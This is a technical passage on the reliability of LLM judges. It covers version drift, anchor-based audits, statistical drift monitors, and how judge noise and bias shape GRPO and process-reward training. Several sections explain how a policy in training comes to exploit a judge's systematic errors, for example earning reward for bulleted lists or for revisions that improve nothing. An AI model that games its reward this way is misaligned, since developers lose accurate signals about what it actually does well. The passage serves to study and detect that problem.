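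The new version of Mistral gave 93% of the pool the same score, yet it still wrote explanations specific to each proposal. When asked only to list defects, it separated clean anchors from flawed ones better than the old version did. Changing the temperature did not affect the scores, but rewording the prompt partly restored their spread. On a separate set of 48 pieces of code, the new version used a range of scores and told correct code from faulty code about as well as the old one. The fault therefore depends on the combination of model, prompt and task, and a developer who had tested the model only on code would have missed it.

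Part of the turnover is random variation. When the same judge scored the pool a second time at temperature 0.6, 24% to 29% of the top 30% changed for the two Qwen versions, and 38% changed for the old Mistral. Turnover after the update exceeded the average rescoring turnover of the old and new versions by 12 percentage points for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral.

Adding these figures gives about 34% for Mistral and 52% for Gemma, not the 59% and 39% in the table, so turnover evidently depends on how the analysis counts it. With so many tied scores, the tie-breaking rule probably explains much of the difference for Mistral. The drop in resolution is firmer evidence than turnover that the new Mistral was unfit for this task.

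Switching to another family was usually more disruptive than updating within one. Across twelve such switches, turnover ranged from 40% to 77%.

### Irrelevant facts and the gap between versions

A new judge might score differently because it knows more about the subject. If so, giving the old and new judges the same facts should bring their scores closer together. Zhang and Yang tested this on 128 proposals with the Qwen and Gemma judges. They added a short list of neutral facts about each proposal to the prompt, such as the datasets it would use. A placebo prompt instead listed general statements about the field, such as a definition of reinforcement learning.

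| Gap between old and new version | No facts | Real facts | Irrelevant facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.32 SD | 0.24 SD | 0.15 SD |
| Gemma | 0.26 SD | 0.23 SD | 0.15 SD |

The irrelevant facts closed at least as much of the gap as the real ones, which suggests that adding a block of text to the prompt had an effect whatever the text said. This effect was statistically clear for Qwen but not for Gemma, and the difference between real and irrelevant facts could be due to chance. Without the irrelevant facts as a placebo, the fall from 0.32 to 0.24 would have looked like evidence that the new Qwen simply knew more.

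The real facts were deliberately neutral and matched only about 5% of the faults that reviewers had found, so the result doesn't rule out that an expert's notes on those faults would help. A second test gave the judges lists of actual defects, which matched 29% of the faults. The lists narrowed the gap for Qwen but hardly changed it for Gemma, and a planned repeat with Mistral showed no benefit.

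A defect list copied from a different proposal also lowered scores, taking 0.95 points off the old Qwen's scores for clean proposals and 0.30 off the new one's. Adding notes or critiques to the judge's prompt could create a similar problem in step scoring. A critique of the wrong step could lower a correct step's score by an amount that changes with the judge's version.

### An audit with about 200 calls

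Zhang and Yang propose that both versions score a set of anchors before the new one goes into use. The audit takes about 200 calls and has three tests, which the developer applies in order:

| Test | Result that signals a problem | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Has the judge lost resolution? | More than half of scores are identical, or clean and flawed anchors are less than 0.30 SD apart | Don't use the new judge |
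| Has the order changed? | The versions' rankings agree less than repeated runs of either version do | Rescore everything, or keep the old judge |
| Has the origin moved? | The versions disagree on which side of the pass mark more than 10% of anchors fall | Recalibrate |

They set these thresholds after seeing most of their data, so they then tested them on two pairs of hosted judges. GPT-5.5 was 0.45 SD stricter than GPT-5.4 on the anchors, and DeepSeek V4 Pro was 0.42 SD more lenient than V4 Flash. The thresholds indicated recalibration in both cases. They checked this for the GPT pair on 220 more proposals, and recalibrating reduced the share of pass/fail decisions on which the two judges disagreed from 33% to 19%.

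Those two diagnoses used only the thresholds for resolution and origin. The anchor rankings also agreed less between the two GPT versions (a tau of 0.85) than between repeated runs of either version (0.89 and 0.92), so by the second test in the table, the developer should have rescored everything. The same is true of the Qwen update, which the study treats mainly as a moved origin. Changes that recalibration fully repairs may therefore be rare in practice.

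Anchor-based estimates of the size of a shift can also be wrong. They were too high for Gemma and too low for the GPT pair, whose shift was 0.73 SD on the larger pool. About 24 anchors were enough to identify a healthy judge if they included both clean and flawed examples, but results close to a threshold needed a larger sample. In Sunkavalli's audit, a monitor of only 20 essays detected four of five version shifts.

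None of these anchors were single steps. An anchor set for scoring steps would need correct and incorrect steps from the same kind of task, with as much surrounding text as the judge sees in training. It could include both versions of step 3, to check that a new judge still distinguishes 158 from 168.

### Did the judge change, or the system?

An audit works when the developer knows that the judge will change. But a provider can update a hosted model without notice, and the developer then sees only that scores have changed. This is especially confusing during training, because the policy's outputs are supposed to change too.

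*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) separates changes in the judge from changes in the system it scores by using anchors, a fixed set of items that people have already scored. At regular intervals, the current judge rescores a randomly chosen anchor, and a program records the gap between its score and the fixed human score. The system's new work never enters the set, so changes in the system can't affect this gap. If the average gap moves, the judge must have changed.

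It is hard to tell when the gap has moved far enough to indicate a real change. A common method runs a statistical test with a 5% false-alarm rate on the most recent scores and repeats it whenever a new score arrives. Each repetition is another chance of a false alarm. On streams of chatbot answers in which nothing changed, this method raised an alarm 75% of the time.

Li replaces it with a series of bets. For each criterion, the program starts with one unit of wealth and bets that the judge has become more lenient. After each anchor, it multiplies its wealth by

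e = 1 + λ(g − q),

where g is the gap rescaled so that 0.5 means the judge agrees with the human score, q is the original judge's average gap, and λ is the stake, which the program sets using earlier anchors only. A second series of bets, with the sign reversed, looks for a harsher judge.

Suppose q is 0.5, the stake is 1, and the judge now scores every anchor 0.2 above the human score on a scale from 0 to 1. Then g is 0.6, and wealth grows by 10% with each anchor, passing 100 after 49 anchors. If the judge hasn't changed, the bets are fair, and wealth grows only by luck. By Ville's inequality, a result from probability theory, a fair series has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100. Five criteria and two directions make ten series, so the chance of any false alarm is at most 10%, however long monitoring lasts and however often the developer looks.

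A separate monitor raises an alarm when the system's own scores fall. If the anchors also trigger an alarm, either earlier or within a set number of items afterwards, the program attributes the fall to the judge. Otherwise, it attributes the fall to the system. When both have changed, the program reports only the judge's change, because we can't tell from a changed judge's scores whether the system got worse.

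The tests used streams of 1,200 chatbot answers or summaries and a set of 200 anchors, with one anchor rescored for every five items. After Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge, the method identified the change in all 60 runs with chatbot answers and in 50 of 60 with summaries. It never attributed the change to the system, partly because the new judge was more lenient and the system monitor detects only falling scores.

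A stricter prompt was a harder test because it lowered scores, which made the system look worse. When the program waited up to 300 items for the anchors to raise an alarm, it correctly identified the judge as the source of the change in 110 of 120 runs with chatbot answers. It was correct in every run with summaries, where the prompt lowered scores more. The anchors typically took 370 items to raise an alarm for chatbot answers and 205 for summaries.

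These results depend on rescoring enough anchors. Li artificially lowered the judge's scores in 120 runs with chatbot answers. With only 50 anchors and one rescored for every 20 items, the program wrongly attributed the drop to the system in 98 of those runs. The larger setup cost about 64% as much as having the strong judge score every item, and the anchors accounted for less than a third of the setup's cost.

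The guarantee assumes that the human scores are still the right standard. If people revise their criteria, as the practitioners using EvalGen did, a judge that follows the new criteria will disagree with the old scores and trigger alarms until someone regrades the anchors.

The method can also miss a change because it tracks only the average gap on each criterion. That average could stay the same if a judge became stricter on weak work and more lenient on strong work, as Gemma did, or if it gave every anchor the old average score. The rescored anchors would still contain evidence of the change, but the developer would also have to check them for ties and changes in ranking.

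## What do inconsistent scores do to the model in training?

A policy in training receives thousands of scores, so the damage from an error depends on whether it averages out. The score of a draft x can be written as

s(x) = q(x) + b(x) + e,

where q is the draft's true quality, b is an error the judge makes every time it scores a draft of that kind, and e is random error that changes from call to call and averages zero. Training moves the policy towards drafts that score higher on average. The random error drops out of that average, so the policy learns to maximise q + b. Random error therefore mostly slows learning, because it takes more attempts to find out which drafts really score higher. Systematic error changes what the policy learns.

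Suppose a judge's scores for the paper order vary with a standard deviation of one point, and the judge adds 0.2 points to any draft with a bulleted list. If two drafts are equally good but only one has bullets, that one scores higher about 56% of the time, which a developer would hardly notice. Over 1,000 pairs, the average difference is still 0.2 points, but the random error in that average is only about 0.045, so the policy will learn to use bullets.

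Training also changes which drafts the judge scores. If few early drafts have the features that b favors, a test on early drafts will find only a small error, and the error will grow as the policy produces more drafts with those features.

Yu observed a similar problem with simulated robots. A model trained on comparisons learned to predict the value of each action, and in one version its predictions replaced the comparisons in the policy's advantage. This policy learned fastest for about 1.2 million steps and then got steadily worse. On the running task it finished with an average total reward of 798, against 1,481 for a policy trained directly on the comparisons. The decline couldn't be detected from the model's accuracy on pairs of states, which stayed at about 67% throughout. Yu attributes the decline to the policy exploiting the model's errors about actions, which accuracy on states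 doesn't measure. A version that combined the predictions with the observed comparisons didn't decline. The same risk arises when a judge labels data once and a process reward model trained on those labels then supplies all the rewards.

### Group normalisation

GRPO calculates each attempt's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from the attempt's reward and dividing the result by the group's standard deviation. *Correct Is Not Enough* (Han, Shi and colleagues, 2026) adds a small constant, δ, to the standard deviation to prevent division by zero. Suppose four equally good attempts score 7.0, 7.1, 6.9 and 7.0. The mean is 7.0 and the standard deviation is about 0.07, so if δ is negligible, the advantages are 0, +1.41, −1.41 and 0. Scores of 7, 9, 5 and 7 would give the same advantages. Random error of a tenth of a point therefore has as much effect on training as a real difference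 of two points.

Whole-number scores have a similar problem. If one of four equally good drafts happens to score 8 and the others score 7, it gets an advantage of +1.73. In a group of G attempts, if one scores higher and the rest tie, its advantage is √(G − 1), which is 2.65 for a group of eight. A random error in one attempt's score therefore has a larger effect on its advantage in a larger group.

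These false advantages cancel out over many groups, because a different draft gets the lucky score each time. But if the policy's attempts become more alike, random error accounts for more of the variance in their scores. Normalisation keeps the advantages just as large, so false advantages make up a growing share of the training signal.

A larger δ would reduce this effect. With δ at 0.1, the draft that scored 7.1 gets an advantage of 0.59, while the one that scored 9 in the second example still gets 1.32. A developer could choose δ to match the judge's measured random error, but this remedy is based on calculation and has not been tested.

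Dividing by the standard deviation can also distort real differences. Yu let a policy choose between an action that always earns 0 and one that earns 1 with 90% probability and −20 otherwise. The second action is worse on average, at −1.1, but the policy learned to choose it in all 20 runs with GRPO. In most groups, that action's advantage comes from the one-point gain, and normalisation makes this gain count about as much as the rare 20-point loss. Without the division, the policy learned to choose the better action. A policy that revises drafts could similarly learn a habit that usually earns a point for clarity but occasionally breaks the solution.

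### When every output gets the same score

A judge that gives every attempt in a group the same score contributes nothing to training, because all the advantages are 0.

Han and colleagues prove a version of this for a judge whose score is only part of the reward. Their policy writes the reasoning for a problem, and a second model, which stays fixed, turns it into an answer that a program checks. Half of the reward comes from the check. The other half is a quality score for the reasoning multiplied by its uplift, which is the increase in the second model's success rate when it receives the reasoning. If the quality score is a constant c, the expected reward is

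½(1 + c)p − ½c·p₀,

where p is the success rate with the reasoning and p₀ the rate without it. The second term is the same for the whole group, so subtracting the mean removes it. The factor ½(1 + c) is also the same for every attempt and doesn't affect their order. The attempts rank exactly as they would without the judge.

When prompted to act as a judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gave the same score, full marks, to 573 of 600 samples of the policy's reasoning. The table shows average accuracy on four programming benchmarks after training with different rewards.

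| Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Program's check only | 52.3% |
| Check, plus prompted judge's score × uplift | 51.5% |
| Check, plus trained scorer's score × uplift | 54.9% |
| Check, plus trained scorer's score without uplift | 51.5% |

The prompted judge did about as well as the check alone, as the lemma predicts. The small drop could be due to chance or to the 27 lower scores. The trained scorer did better, so differences in reasoning quality did contain useful information. It had learned from good solutions paired with deliberately flawed ones, with labels from a language-model judge that could also see the final answer. The prompted judge's failure is therefore stronger evidence about that judge and its prompt than about judges in general.

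The last row suggests a systematic error. Without uplift, the policy earns credit for reasoning that scores well even if it doesn't help the second model. On HumanEval, one of the four benchmarks, accuracy fell to 65.9%, below the 68.9% the policy had before training.

A judge that almost always gives the same score can also be worse than one that always does. If this judge's score were the only reward and low scores were independent, about 31% of groups of eight would contain at least one score below full marks. In those groups, normalisation would turn the difference in scores into large advantages, whether or not the low score was deserved. The new version of Mistral that gave 93% of research proposals the same score would create the same problem.

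Reducing random error doesn't always improve the trained policy. Han and colleagues estimated uplift from one, three or five pairs of runs, and final accuracy was 53.8%, 54.9% and 53.2%. They suggest that averaging more runs cancels small but useful effects. But they also prove that the estimate is correct on average for any number of runs, so more averaging shouldn't remove real effects. The differences in accuracy are at least as likely to come from ordinary variation between training runs.

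### Rewarding the gain between drafts

When the reward is the gain from one draft to the next, random errors partly cancel over a series. Let the score of draft t be s_t = q_t + e_t, where the errors are independent and have variance σ². The reward for revision t is

r_t = s_t − s_(t−1) = (q_t − q_(t−1)) + (e_t − e_(t−1)).

As before, the error variance of each reward is 2σ². But in the sum over T revisions, each score between the first and last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The sum telescopes to

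r_1 + r_2 + … + r_T = s_T − s_0.

If a training system rewards each revision by the change in the judge's score, the rewards add up to the last score minus the first. If each score has an independent error with variance σ², the error variance of this total is 2σ² for any number of revisions. If the judge instead scores T steps separately and the system adds up the scores, the error variance is Tσ², which is ten times as large with 20 steps.

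Whether rewards are gains or separate scores also affects the credit for individual steps, because many training methods credit an action with all the rewards that follow it. With gains, the total for each revision has an error variance of 2σ², whether the revision is the first or the tenth. With separate scores, step 3 of 20 gets the sum of 18 scores, so the errors in the 17 other scores obscure the step's own score. A developer can avoid this by crediting each step only with its own score, but then a step gets no credit for making later steps better.

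Systematic error also telescopes when the reward is the gain in score from one draft to the next. If the judge adds two points for bullets, the policy can earn those points only once, because removing the bullets to add them again loses two points. If the reward is instead the sum of the drafts' scores, every bulleted draft earns the two extra points, so ten of them earn 20.

This protection is easy to lose. With a discount factor γ below 1, which makes later rewards count for less, the sum becomes

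γ^(T−1)·s_T − s_0 + (1 − γ)(s_1 + γs_2 + … + γ^(T−2)·s_(T−1)).

The scores of intermediate drafts now affect the total, and the policy gets more reward by reaching a high score early. Normalising the gains from each revision separately also stops these scores from cancelling, because each score appears in two gains, which are then divided by different numbers.

Rewarding improvements without penalising declines does more damage. Suppose the system replaces every negative gain with 0, and the policy returns the same draft unchanged. The two scores still differ by chance. If their errors are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the average reward is σ/√π, or about 0.56 points when σ is one point. Returning the draft unchanged ten times earns 5.6 points on average. The random error therefore creates a systematic reward for revising, and the policy can learn to make revisions that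 improve nothing.

The errors also cancel only if the system reuses each draft's score. If the judge scores a draft once as the new version and again as the old version for the next revision, the errors no longer match and the total's error variance is 2Tσ². Scoring both drafts in a shared call makes each gain more accurate, so it is better for crediting individual revisions, but the errors still add up over a long series. In the earlier example, where the errors in a shared call correlated at 0.75, each gain had an error variance of 0.5σ². If the calls are independent, the total over T revisions has an error variance of 0.5Tσ². With more than four revisions, this exceeds the 2σ² that results from reusing scores.

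### Which errors change the direction of training?

When the judge compares outputs instead of scoring them, an error reverses a verdict. Yu analysed which reversals matter. Let Δ be the true difference between two trajectories and f(|Δ|) the probability that the judge reverses the verdict, which is always below one half. If the correct verdict is +1 or −1, the average verdict is

sign(Δ) × (1 − 2f(|Δ|)).

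If the judge reverses 25% of its verdicts regardless of how much the compared steps differ, the average effect of every comparison halves. The expected update (the average change training makes to the policy) therefore keeps its direction but is half as large. Individual verdicts vary as much as before, so the signal is weaker relative to the noise.

If errors are concentrated near ties, clear comparisons keep most of their effect. A judge that is wrong on 45% of close pairs and 5% of clear ones gives the close pairs a weight of 0.1 and the clear ones 0.9. The expected update still favors the better trajectory in every pair. Yu describes it as unchanged in this case, but under the formula close comparisons lose weight.

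The proof mentioned earlier, that position bias leaves the expected update unchanged if the order is random, treats the bias as a term added to the comparison. If position instead replaces the judge's verdict in some comparisons, the expected update keeps its direction but shrinks in proportion to the share of verdicts replaced.

Yu tested these predictions on LunarLander by taking perfect comparisons and reversing about 25% of the verdicts in each case. One method used the comparisons alone. The other subtracted a baseline predicted from the two starting states by a model trained on the same comparisons. The table shows the average final reward over ten runs.

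| Errors | Comparisons alone | With learned baseline |
|---|---|---|
| None | 262 | 258 |
| Uniform | 70 | 259 |
| Concentrated near ties | 258 | 261 |
| Position bias | 250 | 263 |
| First item wins when the judge is unsure | 249 | 263 |

Uniform errors severely damaged the first method but did not harm the second, so the expected update must still have pointed in a useful direction. The learned baseline evidently removed enough noise for the policy to follow it.

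The size of the expected update doesn't fully explain the table. If the order is random and position alone decides half of all verdicts, position bias reverses 25% of them and halves the expected update, just as uniform errors at the same rate do. Yet position bias did little harm. How errors are distributed across a group probably matters as well as how many there are.

### Training with a real judge

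Yu also ran a pilot in which an actual judge, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, supplied the comparisons. In this version, the spacecraft had to finish on the left half of the landing pad, a requirement that the standard reward does not account for. The judge received the goal and the requirement in plain language and ranked descriptions of the trajectories at every 20th time step.

In a check before training, the judge compared pairs of landings, one on the left and one on the right, and chose the left one 98% of the time. But in the first training attempt, every policy crashed in every episode. The check hadn't covered pairs of crashes, which make up almost all comparisons early in training. The descriptions given to the judge also omitted speed and leg contact, so it couldn't distinguish a near-landing from a high-speed impact.

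The second attempt, which added this information, raised the judge's accuracy on clearly different crashes from 74% to 78%. Its accuracy on similar crashes stayed close to chance, at 53%.

| Training signal | Runs | Landed | Crashed | Finished on the left, if not crashed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard reward | 10 | 81% | 5% | 52% |
| Perfect comparisons every 20 steps | 10 | 92% | 2% | 80% |
| Judge's comparisons, second attempt | 5 | 27% | 30% | 99% |

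All five policies trained with the judge met the requirement, finishing on the left in at least 97% of episodes without a crash. However, that measure includes the 43% of all episodes that ran out of time before the craft had officially landed. The landing rate was far below the 80% that Yu had required in advance for more runs, so the pilot stopped at five.

Yu attributes the low landing rate to errors on similar crashes, but errors near ties hardly mattered in the artificial-error experiment. The real judge's errors, though, were more frequent than the artificial ones and less confined to close pairs. It got 22% of clearly different crashes wrong, and it agreed with the perfect comparisons only 60% to 69% of the time during training.

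The timed-out episodes may have a different cause. In the earlier test of judging formats, many timed-out craft were standing still on the pad with their engines firing slightly, and the judges' instructions didn't mention engines. If the judge in the pilot also treated such an ending as a success, the policy would have earned little extra reward for switching the engines off. That would be a systematic error, which more training wouldn't correct. The pilot didn't test this explanation.

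### Process rewards for deductive reasoning

Process rewards can also fail for reasons other than inconsistent scores. In *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning*, Liu, Dhole and colleagues (November 2025) reported that none of the many process rewards they tried worked. They trained three small models on two tasks: working out the price of a dish from a chain of statements about other prices, and deciding whether a conclusion followed from a set of rules. About half of the questions had a missing or altered link, and for these the right response was "Unknown" on the first task and "No" on the second.

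On the price task, GRPO with a reward for the final answer trained all three models to answer "Unknown" every time, which was right for the unanswerable questions but wrong for all the others. Once all attempts at a question give the same answer, they earn the same reward for correctness, so comparing them no longer helps the policy find the right answer.

A good process reward could still distinguish these attempts. Liu and colleagues tried getting process rewards from a language-model judge, from a program that matched intermediate values, and from a measure of the model's uncertainty. They also varied how they divided the reasoning into steps and how they combined process and outcome rewards. None of these designs gave a useful signal on either task, but the paper reports no figures for them.

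The program failed even though its fixed rule for matching values is perfectly repeatable, so random variation in a judge's scores can't explain all the failures. A lack of good attempts may have been a bigger obstacle. Rewards for steps can't teach much if the policy almost never produces a step worth rewarding, and adding a correct solution to each group of attempts raised the 1.7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the price task from 50.0% to 99.3%.

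### Rubrics for tool use

In *SCRIBE* (January 2026), Jiang and Ferraro had more success with judge-based process rewards. They trained small models on mathematics and tool use, with GPT-5-mini as the judge. They first grouped similar subgoals from past solutions and wrote a rubric for each group, listing common mistakes and the score each should receive. During training, a second model divided each attempt into subgoals and found the matching rubrics, and the judge scored each subgoal from 0 to 3. To keep the scores consistent, the training system also compared them across several prompt wordings and rescored a fixed set of subgoals.

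The comparison method used the same judge to score individual steps without these rubrics. The table gives results for a 4-billion-parameter model. BFCL is a benchmark for calling software tools. The weight is the process reward's share of the total reward, and the rest comes from the final answer.

| Training | MATH500 | AIME 2025 | BFCL |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.1 | 43.3 | 33.0 |
| Judge scores individual steps | 92.3 | 51.7 | 44.6 |
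| Judge scores subgoals with rubrics, weight 0.1 | 92.1 | 51.7 | 33.3 |
| The same, weight 0.3 | 95.8 | 63.3 | 51.3 |
| The same, weight 0.5 | 91.0 | 51.7 | 36.1 |
| The same, weight 0.7 | 82.7 | 33.4 | 29.9 |

At a weight of 0.3, the rubrics improved all three results. The policy's success on repeated attempts at the same subgoal also became less variable during training. Jiang and Ferraro attribute the improvement to more consistent rewards, but the method changed several things at once. The judge scored subgoals instead of steps, used more specific criteria and had its scores checked for consistency. More accurate scores could have produced the same gain even if they were no more repeatable.

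The weight also mattered more than the rubrics. On BFCL, raising the weight from 0.1 to 0.3 added 18 points, while the rubrics added 6.7 points over step scoring at the best weight. At weights of 0.1 and 0.5, the method with rubrics did worse on BFCL than plain step scoring. Such a sharp peak suggests that the result may depend on careful tuning or on variation between training runs.

At a weight of 0.7, the policy did worse on all three benchmarks than it had before training. The policy may have been learning the judge's systematic errors, since a larger process reward gives it more reward for steps the judge overrates and makes a wrong final answer reduce the total reward by a smaller share. Random error could also have contributed, because a higher weight increases the noise in the total reward. Scoring the policy's outputs again at the end of training, with the same judge and with people,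 would help to distinguish these explanations. If the judge's average score had risen while the human ratings fell, systematic error would be the better explanation.

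## How can a judge be checked before its scores are used?

The usual check is to run the judge on a public set of labelled examples and count how often it agrees with the labels. High agreement is good evidence only if the judge had to assess quality to reach it. If the better answer in each pair is usually the shorter one, a program that only counts words will also agree with many of the labels.

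### Validation power

In August 2026, Chen and colleagues measured how often such programs correctly predicted which answer in a pair was labeled as preferred, using only surface features such as length, punctuation, formatting and the number of hedging words. They report that the programs reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels in five public sets, where random guessing gives 50%. The range comes from only four sets, because the fifth, HelpSteer2, rates answers one at a time and has no pairs.

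| Label set | Labels reproduced from pairs | The same, corrected for chance | Single answers, corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench | 54.7% | 0.095 | 0.221 |
| RewardBench | 62.4% | 0.249 | 0.303 |
| RewardBench 2 | 62.4% | 0.248 | 0.200 |
| MT-Bench (human votes) | 67.4% | 0.348 | 0.300 |

RewardBench's designers tried to keep judges from scoring higher by preferring long answers. Chen and colleagues report that this made the benchmark favor short answers instead, and that always picking the shorter answer is correct on 59.7% of pairs.

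The paper defines a label set's validation power as

VP = a_human − a_surface,

where a_human is the human ceiling, the agreement that people reach with the labels, and a_surface is the agreement of the best surface predictor. Both are corrected for chance and measured in the format the judge will use. Suppose people agree with MT-Bench's votes at 0.60. The validation power is then about 0.25, and a judge that scores 0.40 has beaten the surface predictor by only 0.05. If the validation power is near zero, no level of agreement shows that the judge assesses quality. The paper reports no human ceilings, so the true validation power of these sets is still unknown.

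Chen and colleagues also overstate the difference between pairs and single answers, though surface features clearly help prediction in both formats. They argue that a weakness shows up in pairs but not in single answers, because the figures are 55% to 67% for pairs and only 0.07 to 0.30 for single answers. But only the single-answer figures are corrected for chance. On the same scale, the figures for pairs are 0.10 to 0.35, and two of the four sets are harder to predict from pairs than from single answers.

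None of these sets has step labels. A step benchmark could have the same weakness if a model created its wrong steps by rewriting correct ones, as in PRMBench, because the rewrites may contain traces of that model's style. In one set whose labels came directly from how each answer was made, the surface predictor picked the preferred answer in 99.6% of pairs.

### An audit for revised solutions

A developer can avoid much of this by testing the judge on the work it will score. Suppose the developer plans to reward a policy for repairing its solutions to problems like the paper order, using a judge that marks each step valid or invalid. The results in this example are invented, but the intervals are correctly calculated from them.

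The developer has the current policy solve 40 problems and picks one step at random from each solution. Old solutions, or another model's, might contain different mistakes. Several steps from one solution would add less information than the same number from different solutions, because a judge's errors on them are related.

If the policy gets 90% of its steps right, this sample has only about four wrong ones. A judge that catches three of the four could have a true detection rate from 0.30 to 0.95. So the developer also draws steps from failed attempts until the sample has 40 correct and 40 wrong steps.

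Three annotators label every step without seeing the judge's verdict or knowing which draft came first. The rate at which they agree with one another is a rough upper limit on how often the judge can be expected to agree with them. The developer then checks whether a step's length or layout alone predicts its label, and collects different steps if so.

Next come the calls to the judge, with the same prompt, model and temperature as in training:

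- It scores each of the 40 random steps five times.
- It scores 40 steps before and after an unrelated edit, such as a new layout or 12 × 14 in place of 14 × 12.
- It scores another 40 before and after a relevant edit. Half of these edits repair a mistake and half introduce one.
- It scores 40 pairs of attempts at the same problem, where the annotators agree which attempt is sounder.

The last test follows Landesberg's advice that an audit should report the ranking within a task and the share of ties, as well as overall agreement.

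For a proportion p measured on n items, the 95% Wilson interval is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

If 36 of the 40 random steps get the same verdict in all five calls, p is 0.9 and the interval runs from about 0.77 to 0.96. The developer sets the required rates before seeing any results.

| Check | Result | 95% interval | Required | Use ruled out if the rate is too low |
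|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same verdict in all five calls | 36 of 40 | 0.77–0.96 | 0.80 | Rewarding a step after a single call |
| Accepts a correct step | 38 of 40 | 0.83–0.99 | 0.80 | Penalising every step the judge rejects |
| Rejects a wrong step | 24 of 40 | 0.45–0.74 | 0.75 | Labelling training data with no second check |
| Same verdict after an unrelated edit | 38 of 40 | 0.83–0.99 | 0.80 | Rewarding the gain between drafts |
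| Right change of verdict after a relevant edit | 23 of 40 | 0.42–0.71 | 0.75 | Rewarding repairs |
| Higher score for the sounder attempt | 20 of 40 | 0.35–0.65 | 0.70 | Using separate scores within a GRPO group |

A result rules out a use if the whole interval lies below the required rate, and supports it if the whole interval lies above. Otherwise the developer needs more data. Here the repeated calls are inconclusive because the interval's lower end, 0.77, is below the required 0.80. If 180 of 200 steps had been stable, the same 90% rate would have given an interval of 0.85 to 0.93, which would support the use.

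The results on the relevant edits are enough to show that the developer shouldn't use the judge to reward repairs. Even at the top of the interval, the judge misses more than a quarter of the changes.

In the ranking test, 15 of the 20 failures were ties and only five were wrong orderings. Pairwise comparison might therefore work where separate scores don't, though it would need its own test. The judge could also flag steps for people to review, since it rarely rejects a correct one.

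If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one of six 95% intervals misses the true rate is about 26%, so a judge that passes narrowly is worth testing on a second sample. The results apply only to the current policy. An anchor set can show whether the judge has changed since the audit, but the developer needs new steps from a later policy to find out how the judge handles that policy's mistakes.

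### When judges disagree

Human labels are the expensive part of an audit, so an auditor might instead run several judges and trust the verdicts they agree on. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) gives good evidence of how far that agreement can be trusted. Its benchmark, from July 2026, is one long report on 25 topics, with deliberate errors in about 60% of its cited claims. For each of 624 claim-source pairs, a judge decides whether the source is relevant and whether it supports the claim. The task is fairly close to step scoring because each verdict concerns one small piece of a longer text.

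Six models labelled all 1,248 decisions, and a person settled the 378 on which they disagreed. Of these disagreements, 263 were about relevance and 115 were about factual support. Much of this gap came from the prompt, because the relevance question partly asked whether the source supported the claim. The models therefore split on sources that covered the right topic but contradicted the claim. Disagreement like this suggests that the criterion needs rewriting, and a stronger judge wouldn't solve the problem.

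None of the six models could safely replace the human labeler. On the disputed cases, they matched the human label between 38% and 85% of the time on relevance and between 43% and 67% on support.

Of the eight judges the study later tested, GPT-OSS-120B and Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with each other most often, on 93.6% of decisions. They also had the two lowest F1 scores on factual support, although the differences were within the margin of error. A developer who sends only disputed steps to annotators will miss errors that all the judges share, so the sample for human review should also include steps on which the judges agree.

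Cheaper judges were competitive with more expensive ones. The cost per decision varied by a factor of 49, and GPT-5-mini, the third-cheapest judge, had the best F1 on relevance, at 0.908. Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost about 14 times as much and scored 0.700. On support, scores ranged from 0.649 to 0.750 and all the intervals overlapped. The leaders on relevance and support, GPT-5-mini and Claude Opus 4.6, had both helped label the benchmark, which may have raised their scores. The person who checked the labels worked from the models' decisions instead of labelling blind, and the benchmark is a single document.

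Similar F1 scores can hide opposite errors. On support, GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.671 and GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.649. The published rates imply these counts:

| Judge | Supported claims rejected (of about 115) | Unsupported claims accepted (of about 509) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 21 | 71 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 54 | 12 |

A policy trained on GPT-5.4-mini's scores would often earn credit for unsupported claims, while one trained on GPT-OSS-120B's scores would often lose credit for supported claims and might learn to cite less. Leung and colleagues say the main fault on this question is excessive strictness. That fits GPT-OSS-120B, but GPT-5.4-mini was too lenient more than three times as often as it was too strict.

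### Correcting a pass rate

When the developer knows how often a judge makes each kind of error, simple algebra can correct its overall pass rate. Let θ be the true share of correct steps, FPR the share of wrong steps that the judge accepts (its false-positive rate), and FNR the share of correct steps that it rejects (its false-negative rate). The judge's pass rate is then

p = (1 − FNR)θ + FPR(1 − θ),

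and solving for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which dates from 1978:

θ = (p − FPR) / (1 − FPR − FNR).

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction for judge-based results, with a confidence interval that accounts for error in the estimated rates.

The judge in the audit accepted 16 of 40 wrong steps and rejected 2 of 40 correct ones, so its false positive rate (FPR) is 0.40 and its false negative rate (FNR) is 0.05. If it passes 80% of the policy's steps, the corrected estimate of the share that are correct is (0.80 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40 − 0.05) = 0.40 / 0.55, or about 73%.

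That figure is uncertain because the interval for rejecting wrong steps ran from 0.45 to 0.74, which alone would put the corrected share anywhere from about 63% to 78%. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) note that corrections of this type are fragile when human labels are scarce. They instead estimate the error rates and the true rate together and keep the error rates within plausible limits, which lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9%.

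The correction becomes unstable when the denominator is small, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out. With an FPR of 0.50 and an FNR of 0.40, the denominator is 0.10, so a one-point change in the judge's pass rate moves the estimate by ten points.

Correcting a judge's scores with error rates from an audit also assumes that those rates are the same in the new work. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) acknowledges this assumption when it applies rates measured on 164 labelled pairs to a set of 65,704. The assumption is likely to fail in training because the policy changes. The error rates must also be measured on the same unit as the rate being corrected. *Catching One in Five* (2026) warns against correcting a failure rate for single turns of a conversation with an error rate measured on whole patterns of failure. Similarly, error rates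 for whole solutions can't be used to correct a pass rate for steps.

Correcting the pass rate, even perfectly, doesn't fix the individual rewards. Out of 100 steps, the judge passes 80, and about 11 of those are wrong. The formula gives the number of wrong steps but not which ones they are, so each still receives full credit.

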